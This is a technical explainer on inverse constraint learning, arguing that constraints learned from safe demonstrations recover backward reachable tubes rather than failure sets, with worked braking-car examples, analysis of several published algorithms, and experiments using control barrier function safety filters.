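Some ambiguity in constraint learning has a different cause. Chou and colleagues counted the possible constraints on a grid of 25 cells, where the expert took the shortest permitted path. There are about 33.5 million ways to mark the cells as safe or unsafe. Four demonstrations narrowed these to 256, and adding the shorter paths that the expert had not taken narrowed them to three. Two cells remained in doubt because every shorter path through one also went through the other, so either or both could be unsafe. A reward other than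 path length might have separated these constraints. But if the dynamics stay the same, no reward can separate two constraints with the same BRT. Extra assumptions can narrow the choice, and the constraint a learner returns depends on its algorithm.

### Typical disturbances and accepted risks

The proof relies on every policy leading to failure from a state in the BRT. With a disturbance, failure is certain only in the worst case, and the expert may encounter milder conditions. The lemma still holds if the expert's policy keeps it out of the failure set under every disturbance. But $J$ is an average over runs, and the lemma does not specify which disturbances occur in those runs.

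Suppose 99 of 100 roads leading to a wall are flat, and one slopes down toward it, accelerating the car by 2 m/s². The driver can't tell them apart in advance. To be safe on all of them at 20 m/s, she must start braking 33 m from the wall. If she accepts a 1% chance of a crash, she can wait until just over 25 m. She then stops in time on every flat road and hits the wall at about 10 m/s on the sloping one. A dataset of safe demonstrations would include her 99 runs on flat roads and leave out the crash. All 99 pass through states in the worst-case BRT, so a learner that treats those states as safe would infer the smaller BRT of a flat road.

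More generally, an expert's demonstrations can reveal only the states from which no policy keeps the chance of failure within her tolerance. This set depends on the vehicle, how often bad conditions occur, and how much risk she accepts. Published formulations often set the tolerance to zero, which is still a weaker requirement than a worst-case rule. Zhang and colleagues require the expert to satisfy the constraint with probability 1 at every step, and Massiani and colleagues define their viability kernel the same way. If the expert faces independent disturbances of every strength up to the limit, this requirement comes close to a worst-case rule, because a long series of nearly worst disturbances has a small but positive chance of occurring. If some disturbances within the limit never occur, the demonstrations reveal a smaller set than they would under a worst-case rule.

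The lemma can fail when the tolerance is above zero, even without a disturbance. If a car drives into the wall at 20 m/s without braking, it spends 1.25 seconds in the BRT before touching the wall. A limit on expected time in the BRT is therefore stricter than the same limit on expected time in the failure set, and the two limits permit different policies.

Experts trained by reinforcement learning often take small risks too, because their designers replace the constraint with a penalty for failure. For policies that also earn an entropy bonus, Massiani and colleagues found that no finite penalty exactly reproduces the constrained policy, though a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes. Above a certain finite penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as under the constraint, but the policy still gives unsafe actions a small probability, so some of its runs enter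 the BRT. Without disturbances, these runs all end in failure if they last long enough, so discarding failed runs removes them, but with disturbances some survive and stay in the dataset.

The entropy bonus also has an opposite effect, in that it tends to keep policies away from the edge of the BRT. A safe policy can spread its choices only over the safe actions, so its entropy in a given state is at most the logarithm of their number. If a car has ten levels of braking and all of them are safe, the bonus can reach $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. At the edge of the BRT, only full braking is safe, so the bonus is $\ln 1 = 0$. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that a larger bonus moved the most likely path farther from the cliff and made the trip longer. The policy still visits states near the edge occasionally, but a limited set of demonstrations may contain few or none of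 them. The learner may then mistake this strip of safe states for part of the constraint and infer a set larger than the BRT, as it may with Yang and Sibai's experts who avoid safe states for other reasons.

### Tasks that end

The BRT covers all future time, while $J$ in the lemma covers a run of length $T$. A run that enters the BRT is bound to fail, but the failure may come after $T$, where $J$ does not count it. The lemma is exact if the task never ends or if the expert keeps following the rule after the task ends. Otherwise the proof fails at the step where the run "goes on to enter the failure set".

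Suppose the race to the line ends when the car crosses it, and the driver does not care what happens next. She never brakes and crosses the line after 3 seconds at 20 m/s. She drives the last 24 m inside the BRT without touching the wall.

A corrected version of the lemma uses tubes with a finite horizon. Let $\text{BRT}_\tau(\mathcal{F})$ be the tube with a horizon of $\tau$ seconds. An expert whose only rule is to avoid failure until time $T$ must be outside $\text{BRT}_{T-t}(\mathcal{F})$ at each time $t$, and the proof is the same as before. The tube she has to avoid shrinks as the time left runs out. For the car at 20 m/s, it shrinks as follows:

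| Time left (s) | Distance from the wall that the car must exceed (m) |
|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | 25 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 |

At the last instant, the tube is the failure set. A learner that ignores time and pools all the states the experts visited counts a state as safe if any expert was ever there, even at the end of a run. With enough tasks that end at speed near the wall, the only states left unvisited would be the wall and whatever the car could not reach. Such demonstrations would reveal the failure set rather than the BRT. A learner that recorded the time left along with each state could still recover the tube for each amount of time left.

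Trained agents do exploit the end of a task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in a fixed time. When they gave it the time remaining as an input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

They also give a minimal example with two states. The agent starts in state A, where waiting earns no reward and jumping to state B earns a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of $-1$. If the task lasts $T$ steps, the best policy waits for $T - 1$ steps and jumps on the last. Every demonstration would include B, so an observer who pooled them would conclude that B was acceptable.

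Deadlines can also change how much risk an expert accepts. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of causing a collision. With unlimited time, a car that only waits is certain to arrive, while one that only overtakes arrives about 35% of the time. When time is short, waiting may not be enough, and an agent that knows how much time remains learns to adjust its choices accordingly. Demonstrations from a driver in a hurry would therefore include overtaking in the oncoming lane, which a driver with unlimited time would never do.

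When an expert is trained in simulation, the designer decides whether training accounts for what would happen after a run ends. Pardo and colleagues recommend that when a run stops only because of a training time limit, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued. A robot trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Such an expert has a reason to avoid states that would lead to a later fall, so even in short recordings it avoids roughly the infinite-horizon tube. The same is true of a human driver, who still has to stop the car after the recording ends.

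## How the learning algorithm arrives at the larger set

Safe demonstrations fit the failure set, the BRT and many other sets equally well (Lemma 4.1), so the learned set depends on the algorithm. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that, in the idealised case of an exact solver and unlimited data, one round of inverse constraint learning returns the BRT (Theorem 4.2). The proof compares how often two policies visit each state, so the result depends on how much of the state space both policies cover.

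### The expert and the first learner

Both policies maximise reward plus an entropy bonus:

$$P_{\mathbb{H}}(\pi) = J(\pi, r) + \mathbb{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathbb{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\int -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, dt\Big].$$

The expert $\pi^E$ maximises this objective among policies that never enter the failure set. The learner starts with a constraint $\hat{c}_0$ that assigns zero to every state. Every policy satisfies this constraint, so the first learner policy, $\hat{\pi}_0$, maximises the same objective without restriction. In the forest example, it drives through a simulator without trees.

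The entropy bonus makes a policy try every available option at least occasionally, so only a constraint can bring an option's probability to zero. Suppose a driver has two options, and the worse one gives her 5 fewer units of reward. If she picks it with a small probability $\varepsilon$, she loses $5\varepsilon$ of reward and gains roughly $\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ of entropy. The gain exceeds the loss once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The best choice is $\varepsilon = 1/(1 + e^5)$, or about 0.7%. If the difference were 20 units, she would still pick the worse option about twice in a billion times.

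The first learner therefore gives some probability to every run the car can physically make. The expert gives some probability to every run that stays out of the BRT and none to the others, because it can never take an action that leads into the BRT.

### The classifier between their states

The constraint player now looks for a function that separates the two policies' states:

$$\hat{c}_1 = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{s^+ \sim \hat{\pi}_0,\; s^- \sim \pi^E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(s^+) - c(s^-)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

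The objective compares one state drawn from the learner's runs with one drawn from the expert's, and it is higher when the learner's state has the higher score.

Let $\rho_0(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ be the visitation densities of the learner and the expert, meaning how much of their time they spend at $s$. The best scores follow from looking at any two states $x$ and $y$. The draw takes $x$ from the learner and $y$ from the expert with weight $\rho_0(x)\rho_E(y)$, and the other way round with weight $\rho_0(y)\rho_E(x)$. With $\Delta = c(x) - c(y)$, the two cases contribute

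$$\rho_0(x)\rho_E(y) \log \sigma(\Delta) + \rho_0(y)\rho_E(x) \log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is largest when

$$e^{\Delta} = \frac{\rho_0(x)/\rho_E(x)}{\rho_0(y)/\rho_E(y)}.$$

One function achieves this for every pair of states at once:

$$\hat{c}_1(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the objective, because the objective contains only differences between scores. The constant also doesn't affect which scores are infinite.

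The table shows this log ratio for a state where the learner's density is 0.02. The last column gives the score from a different classifier, used by Yang and Sibai, which is a network trained with a squared error to output 1 on the learner's states and −1 on the expert's. If both policies supply the same number of states, the best output is $(\rho_0 - \rho_E)/(\rho_0 + \rho_E)$, which increases with the log ratio but stays between −1 and 1.

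| Learner density | Expert density | Log ratio | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | −1.39 | −0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.39 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.00002 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.02 | 0 | ∞ | 1 |

Inside the BRT, the expert's density is zero and the learner's is positive, so the score is infinite. Everywhere else both densities are positive and the score is finite, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the BRT. The wall gets the same score as a point 20 m in front of it at 20 m/s, because both are states that the learner visits and the expert does not.

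A real network can't output infinity, so an engineer has to choose a threshold. Yang and Sibai set it between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the system, and mark a state as unsafe when its score reaches that value. A state scores 0.6 when the learner visits it four times as often as the expert, as in the third row of the table, and 0.3 when the learner visits it a little less than twice as often. Either threshold can mark some safe states as unsafe, even though the expert visited them.

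The theorem also relies on the logarithm in the classifier. Kim and colleagues' original game has no logarithm and limits scores to between −1 and 1. If the constraint player could pick any function in that range, the best score after one round would be 1 wherever $\rho_0(s)$ exceeds $\rho_E(s)$, even slightly. Their regulariser and limit on the experts' scores make this less extreme, but the objective does not single out the BRT as the log ratio does.

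### Later rounds

The theorem covers one round. In a second exact round, the new learner would maximise the same objective as the expert while avoiding the BRT instead of the failure set. By Lemma 4.1 these two problems have the same solutions, and the entropy bonus makes the solution unique, so the new learner would have the same policy as the expert.

If the constraint player looked only at this copy, it would lose its evidence, because neither policy now enters the BRT. The algorithm avoids this by averaging over the learners from all rounds. After two rounds the ratio is

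$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\rho_0(s) + \rho_E(s)\big)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

which is still infinite on the BRT. For the state with densities of 0.02 and 0.005, it falls from 4 to 2.5, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. With a finite cutoff, extra rounds can thus clear safe states that the expert visits rarely. They can't clear a safe state that the expert never visits.

### Many tasks instead of a varied expert

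Few real experts behave with the randomness that the theorem requires. A commuter takes the same road every day. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* therefore adds a remark that replaces the single expert's density with a sum over $K$ tasks:

$$\rho_E(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_{\pi_E^k}(s).$$

Every term is zero inside the BRT, so the sum is also zero. Outside the BRT, the sum is positive at any state that at least one expert visits. The experts no longer have to vary their own behaviour, as long as their tasks take them to different places.

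If each task covered a random 2% of the safe states, 50 tasks would leave about 36% of those states unvisited, and 200 tasks would leave about 2%. Real routes leave more unvisited, because they overlap on the same efficient paths and rarely reach out-of-the-way states.

Pooling relaxes only the requirement on the expert. The learner still has to reach the whole BRT, which it would not do without an entropy bonus. In the wall example, the fastest unconstrained learner drives at 20 m/s all the way, so the classifier could mark only states at that speed. A car 10 m from the wall at 15 m/s is also inside the BRT, since it needs 14 m to stop, but no learner would have been in that state yet. The classifier would mark more of these states in later rounds, as the learner tried slightly slower approaches.

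Kim and colleagues bound the number of tasks needed for a more modest goal. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and there are enough training tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint do nearly as well as the experts on average, in both reward and safety. The required number grows with the square of the run length divided by the permitted error, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The guarantee holds even if the learned constraint wrongly forbids areas that no task would cross.

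### Safe states the expert never reaches

The proof assumes that the expert's density is positive on every safe state. This assumption can fail even with unlimited data and a perfectly varied expert. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from comparing the two densities.

Suppose a ring of trunks surrounds a clearing, and the gaps are too narrow for the car. A car inside the clearing could circle there forever, so those states are safe. But every way in lies inside the BRT, so the expert never enters. The first learner, whose simulator has no trees, drives straight in. Its density in the clearing is positive and the expert's is zero, so the classifier marks the clearing as forbidden. (A simulator that ended each run at the first collision would keep the learner out, but it would already have to contain the constraint.)

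Momentum produces the same effect without any unusual geometry. Suppose a car that can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in either direction is 10 m from the wall and driving away at 20 m/s. This state is safe. But the car needs 25 m to reach that speed from rest, so it must have been doing at least 15 m/s as it left the wall. An expert who starts from rest cannot reach this state without passing through the wall, while an unconstrained learner can overshoot the wall, turn back and drive out of it.

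The classifier therefore marks every state with $d \le v^2/(2b)$ as unsafe, whether the car is approaching the wall or leaving it. If the car can reverse as fast as it drives forward, half of the marked states in front of the wall are safe.

The theorem is exact only if the expert can also reach every safe state from its starting states by a safe route. Otherwise, one exact round marks the states that the learner can reach but the expert can't reach safely. These include the part of the BRT that the learner can reach, along with any safe pockets like the clearing. Starting some demonstrations inside the pockets fixes this. The extra forbidden states don't matter for the same car starting outside, since it could enter them only by crashing first. They do matter for a car that starts inside, or for one with a stronger engine that can get up to speed in less than 25 m.

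States that neither policy visits are a separate problem. The ratio there is zero divided by zero and the classifier has no data, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

With limited data, the demonstrations also miss some states that the expert could reach. If each run has a 0.7% chance of including a particular safe detour, there is about a one in four chance that 200 runs never include it. If reaching a state takes two such detours in a row, the chance of missing it is 99%. The classifier treats a missing state the same way it treats the wall. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* attributes the classification errors in its own experiments to this kind of gap, since the computation required limited them to about 200 tasks.

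The algorithm is especially likely to make this error on the ground just behind a tree. The unconstrained learner drives through the trunk and continues along the straight line, so it visits that ground often. The expert steers around the tree and may rejoin the line many metres beyond it. Unless another task takes an expert there, the inferred constraint will extend well behind the tree into safe ground.

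### Algorithms that prefer small constraints

The classifier in the theorem marks every state that only the learner visits. Other algorithms break ties in favour of the smallest constraint, which *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes as the usual goal of the field. These algorithms don't necessarily return the failure set, even though it is never larger than the BRT, because the result depends on how they measure size.

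The approach goes back to Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert picks each permitted run $\xi$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi'} e^{R(\xi')}.$$

Forbidding more runs shrinks $Z(C)$, which makes each permitted demonstration more likely. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that permits every demonstration and forbids runs with the greatest total probability. If the constraint's size isn't limited, it forbids everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

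Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one forbidden state, action or feature at a time. At each step, they pick the one that rules out the largest share of the remaining runs. They stop when another addition barely improves the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. Liu and colleagues add an explicit penalty on the size of the constraint to the objective, with a weight the designer sets.

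Scobee and Sastry also apply a rule for states in which every action is forbidden. An agent must not enter such a state, so they forbid the actions that lead to it and repeat this until nothing changes. In a deterministic system with finitely many states, this gives the same result as applying $g$ to compute the BRT. A constraint $C$ and its BRT $g(C)$ therefore assign the same probability to every run, so the choice between them depends on the preference for few forbidden states.

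Applying the selection rule to a small example shows the effect of that preference. A robot moves around a warehouse with one-way ramps and can't turn back once it is on one.

- **Two ramps lead into one pit.** Without a constraint, 30% of runs take one ramp and 20% take the other, so 50% end in the pit. The algorithm picks the pit, which is the failure set. Nothing remains to explain, so it stops.
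- **One ramp forks into two pits.** Here 50% of runs take the ramp, 30% end in one pit and 20% in the other. The algorithm picks the ramp and stops. Neither pit is marked.

In both cases the expert stays off the ramps, and the BRT contains the ramps and the pits. The algorithm returns the narrowest bottleneck on the way to failure, which can be the failure set, the entrance to the BRT, or a layer in between. If it is the entrance, it contains none of the states where failure happens. If one ramp leads to one pit, the ramp and the pit tie, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties.

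Scobee and Sastry's results are consistent with the algorithm marking only what it needs to explain the behaviour. They recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into cells one foot square. The algorithm marked only some of the obstacle's cells, which was enough to make visits to the rest unlikely, and it also marked three cells outside the obstacle. In a simulated grid, it never found a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would rarely make that move anyway. A looser stopping rule finds more of the true constraint but also more spurious constraints, especially with fewer than ten demonstrations.

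In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anwar, Malik and colleagues extended the method to continuous states with a neural network $\zeta$, which outputs a number near 1 for a permitted state-action pair and near 0 for a forbidden one. The score of a run, $\zeta(\tau)$, is the product of these outputs over its steps. To favour the smallest number of constraints that explain the data, they subtract a penalty proportional to $|1 - \zeta(\tau)|$ for each demonstrated run and each run of the learner.

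The penalty, however, applies to whole runs, so it hardly depends on how many states the network forbids. Suppose a learner's run crosses ten steps of the BRT, the last two in the failure set. If the network outputs 0.01 on the last two and 1 elsewhere, the run's score is 0.0001. If it outputs 0.01 on all ten, the score is $10^{-20}$. The penalty is 0.9999 times the weight in the first case and almost exactly 1 times the weight in the second, so allowing the other eight steps barely lowers it.

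The likelihood term pushes the output down at every step of the learner's runs and up at every step of the demonstrations. The demonstrations never enter the BRT, so they don't push the output back up there. The method should therefore tend to learn the BRT despite its penalty. But the downward push stops once the policy has learned to avoid the route, so some steps may end up only partly forbidden.

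Anwar and colleagues found that the penalty and the rest of their training procedure still affected the result. As a baseline, they trained a plain classifier to separate the learner's runs from the expert's. When they reused the constraint it learned with other simulated robots, those robots broke no rules but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint. The researchers concluded that the plain classifier forbade too many state-action pairs.

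The method of Zhang and colleagues also seems likely to return a large set. Its imagined runs stay close to the demonstrations, and its training penalises the absolute value of the constraint on demonstrated states, which pulls that value toward zero, its value at the edge of the forbidden region. At speed, safe demonstrations can come close to the edge of the BRT but not to the wall, so both features favour an inferred edge near the BRT's. Zhang and colleagues note that methods of this family offer few guarantees about how accurately they recover a constraint.

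No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions by comparing the BRT with a constraint inferred by a size-penalised method. Neither Scobee and Sastry nor Anwar and colleagues made this comparison. Scobee and Sastry's state constraints could not have tested the predictions, because an agent on their grid has no momentum. It can always step away from a cell beside an obstacle, so the BRT and the failure set are the same. A useful test would need a system like the braking car on a grid of distances and speeds, where the two sets differ by many cells.

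### Constraints on state-action pairs

Theorem 4.2 covers constraints that depend only on the state, but many algorithms, including that of Anwar and colleagues, score state-action pairs. Applying the same argument to the density of pairs gives a somewhat larger set, which contains every pair whose state is in the BRT and every pair that combines a safe state with an action that leads into the BRT.

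For example, suppose the car chooses its braking every tenth of a second and is 26 m from the wall at 20 m/s. This state is safe, but if the driver brakes at less than about 4 m/s² for the next tenth of a second, the car will be inside the BRT. The expert never brakes that gently there, but the unconstrained learner sometimes does. The classifier therefore forbids gentle braking at 26 m and permits hard braking. Beyond 27 m, it permits any braking or none. With a constraint of this form, a policy can check which actions are acceptable without predicting where each one leads.

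Scoring state-action pairs also matters when the expert's rule concerns actions. Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s², but its driver has promised a passenger never to exceed 4 m/s². To avoid the wall at 20 m/s, she must start braking 50 m away instead of 25 m. A classifier that scores only states would label being 40 m from the wall at that speed as forbidden, and would return the BRT of a vehicle with weaker brakes, such as a truck. With state-action pairs, the data would also show that she never brakes hard, even on an open road, which suggests a rule about braking. But the classifier would still label the 40 m state as forbidden, since she is never in it.

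The drawback is that the expert now has to demonstrate every safe action in every safe state. With ten levels of braking, there are ten times as many combinations to cover, and the classifier forbids any combination that the learner tries but the expert never demonstrates.

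## Experiments on the system that supplied the demonstrations

Theorem 4.2 assumes an exact solver and unlimited data, which trained networks and finite datasets only approximate, so *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* also reports an experiment. The researchers simulated a vehicle with only three state variables, which let them compute its true BRT on a grid. They collected demonstrations under two sets of control limits and compared each inferred constraint with the vehicle's BRT under the same limits.

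### A vehicle in the wind

The state is the vehicle's position $(x, y)$ and heading $\theta$. Its dynamics are

$$\dot{x} = (0.6 + v)\cos\theta + d^x, \qquad \dot{y} = (0.6 + v)\sin\theta + d^y, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \omega.$$

The vehicle drives at a nominal speed of 0.6. The policy chooses the turning rate $\omega$ and a positive or negative adjustment $v$ to that speed. The disturbance $(d^x, d^y)$ acts like wind and can reach 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally. The obstacle is a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The paper gives no units, so lengths are assumed to be in metres and times in seconds.

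For the agile vehicle, $v$ and $\omega$ can each range from −1.5 to 1.5. For the non-agile vehicle, the range is −0.7 to 0.7. Adding the nominal speed gives these limits:

| | Agile | Non-agile |
|---|---|---|
| Top forward speed (m/s) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Top reverse speed (m/s) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Top turning rate (radians per second) | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Speed is not part of the state, so neither vehicle has momentum, and both can stop instantly by choosing $v = -0.6$. In still air, either could stop just outside the obstacle and stay there, and both BRTs would equal the failure set. The wind therefore causes the whole difference between the two sets in this experiment.

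When the agile vehicle points straight at the obstacle and the wind pushes it forward, it is safe at any distance because it can reverse at 0.9 m/s, faster than even the strongest diagonal wind. Its worst heading is nearly side-on, because it must turn before it can drive against the wind. In front of a flat wall, the wind can carry it at most about 0.1 m during the turn if the wall is parallel to an axis, and about 0.2 m if the wall is diagonal. The circular obstacle fits behind a flat wall that touches its edge, and shrinking the forbidden set never enlarges the BRT, so the agile vehicle's BRT extends at most about 0.2 m beyond the obstacle. For most headings, it extends much less.

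The non-agile vehicle can reverse at only 0.1 m/s. If it points at the obstacle and a 0.6 m/s wind blows from behind, it drifts forward at 0.5 m/s even in full reverse. To escape, it must turn away, and turning side-on takes 2.2 seconds. If it starts 0.8 m from the edge, the wind can force it into the obstacle in under two seconds, whether it reverses, turns or tries to go around. The agile vehicle could back away from the same position.

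The researchers chose the agile limits to show how an experiment can fail to distinguish the BRT from the failure set. They say that earlier work on inverse constraint learning commonly used agile systems, where the two nearly coincide, and that this gave the impression that the algorithms recover the failure set in general.

### Training and comparison

For each vehicle, the researchers trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. They then recorded about 200 demonstrations per vehicle, each with its own start and goal. The learner received only these demonstrations and ran the multi-task game for five epochs.

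The experimental set-up differs from the theorem's. The inferred constraint is a small neural network whose output stays between −1 and 1, so no state can have an infinite score, and the researchers count a state as forbidden when its score exceeds 0.6. The learner's policies are also small neural networks. The inner step gives the policy a large negative reward whenever it violates the current constraint, instead of using an adjustable multiplier.

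To find the true BRT, they ran a standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver on a grid of 200 points per state variable, eight million in total, until the values stopped changing. The solver started from the obstacle's signed distance, which the learner never saw.

The non-agile vehicle has both a larger computed BRT and a larger inferred constraint. In the published plots, each inferred set resembles its own vehicle's BRT. This is the experiment's best evidence that the algorithm infers the BRT rather than the failure set. Both vehicles faced the same obstacle, so the two inferred sets would have been alike if the algorithm had recovered the failure set.

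Missing data, as well as the BRT, could make the non-agile vehicle's inferred set larger. At top speed, this vehicle's tightest turn has a radius of about 1.9 m, against 1.4 m for the agile one, so an expert in a hurry may pass the obstacle on a wider arc and leave safe ground beside it unvisited. With only 200 demonstrations, the classifier could wrongly forbid some of that ground. Separating the two effects requires measuring how well the inferred set overlaps the BRT, because both effects would increase its size.

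### Which set did the scores use?

The researchers scored the inferred sets on four common measures, averaged over three random seeds (repeats of the training with different random numbers). *Accuracy* is the share of all states that the classifier labels correctly. *Precision* is the share of the states it marks as unsafe that are unsafe. *Recall* is the share of the unsafe states that it marks as unsafe. The *F1 score* combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The researchers report the results in a bar chart and don't give the values in the text.

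The chart's caption and the text also conflict about what the bars measure. According to the caption, the chart compares the inferred set with the "true failure set", which is the obstacle. The text cites the same chart as evidence that the inferred sets approximate the BRTs.

For the non-agile vehicle, these two comparisons could give very different scores. Suppose that the obstacle fills 5% of the state space and the BRT fills 10%:

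| Inferred set | Compared with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the BRT | BRT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly the BRT | Obstacle | 95% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Exactly the obstacle | BRT | 95% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Exactly the obstacle | Obstacle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the caption is right, high scores on all four measures for the non-agile vehicle would count against the paper's thesis, and low precision with high recall would support it. Accuracy is weak evidence either way, because most of the space is free. In this example, a classifier that marked nothing as unsafe would be 90% accurate against the BRT.

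The caption is probably wrong. The researchers attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which makes sense if they compared the inferred sets with the BRT. If they had compared them with the obstacle, even a perfect copy of the non-agile vehicle's BRT would produce errors, however many demonstrations there were. But they don't explicitly say which set they used, so the chart is weaker evidence than the plots.

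The paper also gives the wind limits but not how the simulation generated the wind at each moment. If the wind changed direction at random many times a second, its gusts would mostly cancel out, and the inferred set would be smaller than the worst-case BRT that the solver computed.

### Control barrier functions

Yang and Sibai used inferred constraints on four other simulated systems. They wanted a safety filter, which alters a controller's proposed action only when that action would be unsafe. Their method suits cases in which people can drive safely but can't easily define what they are avoiding, and their example is tailgating.

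The filter needs a function that shows how fast the vehicle may approach danger. A *control barrier function* $B$ is a function of the state whose sign separates a safe region ($B \ge 0$) from everything else. For a system $\dot{s} = f(s) + G(s)a$, in which the action enters linearly, it must satisfy the following condition at every state in the region and slightly beyond it: there is an allowed action $a$ with

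$$\nabla B(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + G(s)a\big) + \alpha(B(s)) \ge 0.$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes under the action $a$. The function $\alpha$ limits how quickly $B$ may fall. It is increasing and equals zero at zero, so $B$ may fall quickly far from danger, where it is large, but may not fall at all at the edge, where it is zero. A controller that varies smoothly enough and always meets this condition keeps the system in the region forever, as long as the gradient of $B$ isn't zero at the edge.

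The filter takes the action $a_{\text{ref}}$ that an ordinary controller proposes, called the reference controller, and finds the closest action that meets the condition:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a} \; \lVert a - a_{\text{ref}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla B(s) \cdot \big(f(s) + G(s)a\big) + \alpha(B(s)) \ge 0.$$

The condition is linear in $a$, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

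For the car in front of the wall, with brakes of 8 m/s², the filter can use the distance left after full braking, $B = d - v^2/16$, where $d$ is the distance from the wall and $v$ is the speed. Braking at a rate $a$ changes $B$ at the rate $v(a/8 - 1)$, which is zero under full braking, so the car can always keep $B$ from falling. The distance $d$ alone would be a worse choice for $B$ because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later, so a moving car at the wall's edge could not keep $d$ from falling.

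Suppose that $\alpha(B) = B$, the car is going at 20 m/s, and its controller never brakes. At 45 m from the wall, $B$ is 20 and is falling at 20 per second, the fastest rate the filter allows, so the filter does nothing. At the same speed but 40 m from the wall, $B$ is 15 and the filter brakes at 2 m/s². It would brake at 6 m/s² at 30 m, and fully at 25 m, the edge of the BRT. With a steeper $\alpha$, the filter would start braking later and then brake harder.

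If the region $B \ge 0$ contains no failures, the filter can keep the system there forever, so every state in the region is safe. The largest region a barrier function can protect is therefore the safe set, and a perfect barrier function's region would end at the edge of the BRT. Designers often train a neural network to serve as $B$, which requires states labeled safe and unsafe. Yang and Sibai take the labels from an inferred constraint.

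### Replacing the learner with a filter

Their method needs the system's dynamics, a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety, and demonstrations from an expert who follows that controller except where safety requires otherwise. The reference controller takes the place of the known reward. Starting from a constraint and a barrier function that are zero everywhere, the program repeats these steps:

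1. Run the reference controller from random starting states and record the states it visits.
2. Label each of these states as unsafe if the current constraint scores it at or above a threshold, and as safe otherwise.
3. Train the barrier function on the labelled states. The training penalises values that are too low on safe states or too high on unsafe ones, and it penalises breaches of the rate condition on steps between safe states.
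4. Run the reference controller again, this time with the new barrier function as a filter.
5. Retrain the constraint to separate the states from these filtered runs from the states in the demonstrations.

The filtered controller replaces the learner's policy in the usual game, so the program doesn't need to train a policy by constrained reinforcement learning in each round. That training limited the experiment with the windy vehicle to about 200 tasks. But the filtered controller doesn't spread its choices as a policy with an entropy bonus does, so the variety in the learner's data comes mostly from the random starting states.

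Training a barrier function in every round is still slow, so Yang and Sibai also propose a shortcut. In all rounds but the last, the program divides the possible actions into a grid and simulates each action on the grid for a short time. Among the actions that don't lead to a forbidden state, it takes the one closest to the reference controller's choice. It trains the barrier function only once, at the end. This works for systems with one or two control inputs, but the grid grows too quickly with more.

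### Four simulated systems

The simplest system is a point that can move in any direction at any moment, which control theorists call a single integrator. It must get to the far side of a circular obstacle of radius 1. Yang and Sibai point out that its BRT equals the obstacle because the point can always stop. This makes it even more agile than the agile vehicle in the wind. Because the failure set and the BRT are identical here, the experiment can't show which one the algorithm recovers.

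The second system is an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Its state is its angle and rate of turning, and it fails if either leaves a fixed range.

The third is a car that drives at a constant speed of 1 and can only steer. It has to get past a square obstacle with sides of length 2. Since it can't stop, its BRT is larger than the square. If it can turn at up to one radian per second, the range the shortcut searches, its tightest turn has a radius of 1. If it heads straight at the middle of a side, it must begin turning at least one unit before the square.

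The last system is a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, simplified to move in a vertical plane. It has six state variables and fails if it touches the ground. It starts about two units up, tilted by about 72 degrees, and has to right itself before it falls too far.

Controllers that already used a barrier function as a filter supplied 150 demonstrations for the point, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor. Yang and Sibai compare filters trained on the labels they inferred with filters trained on the same kind of data with true labels, which come from the expert's own barrier function.

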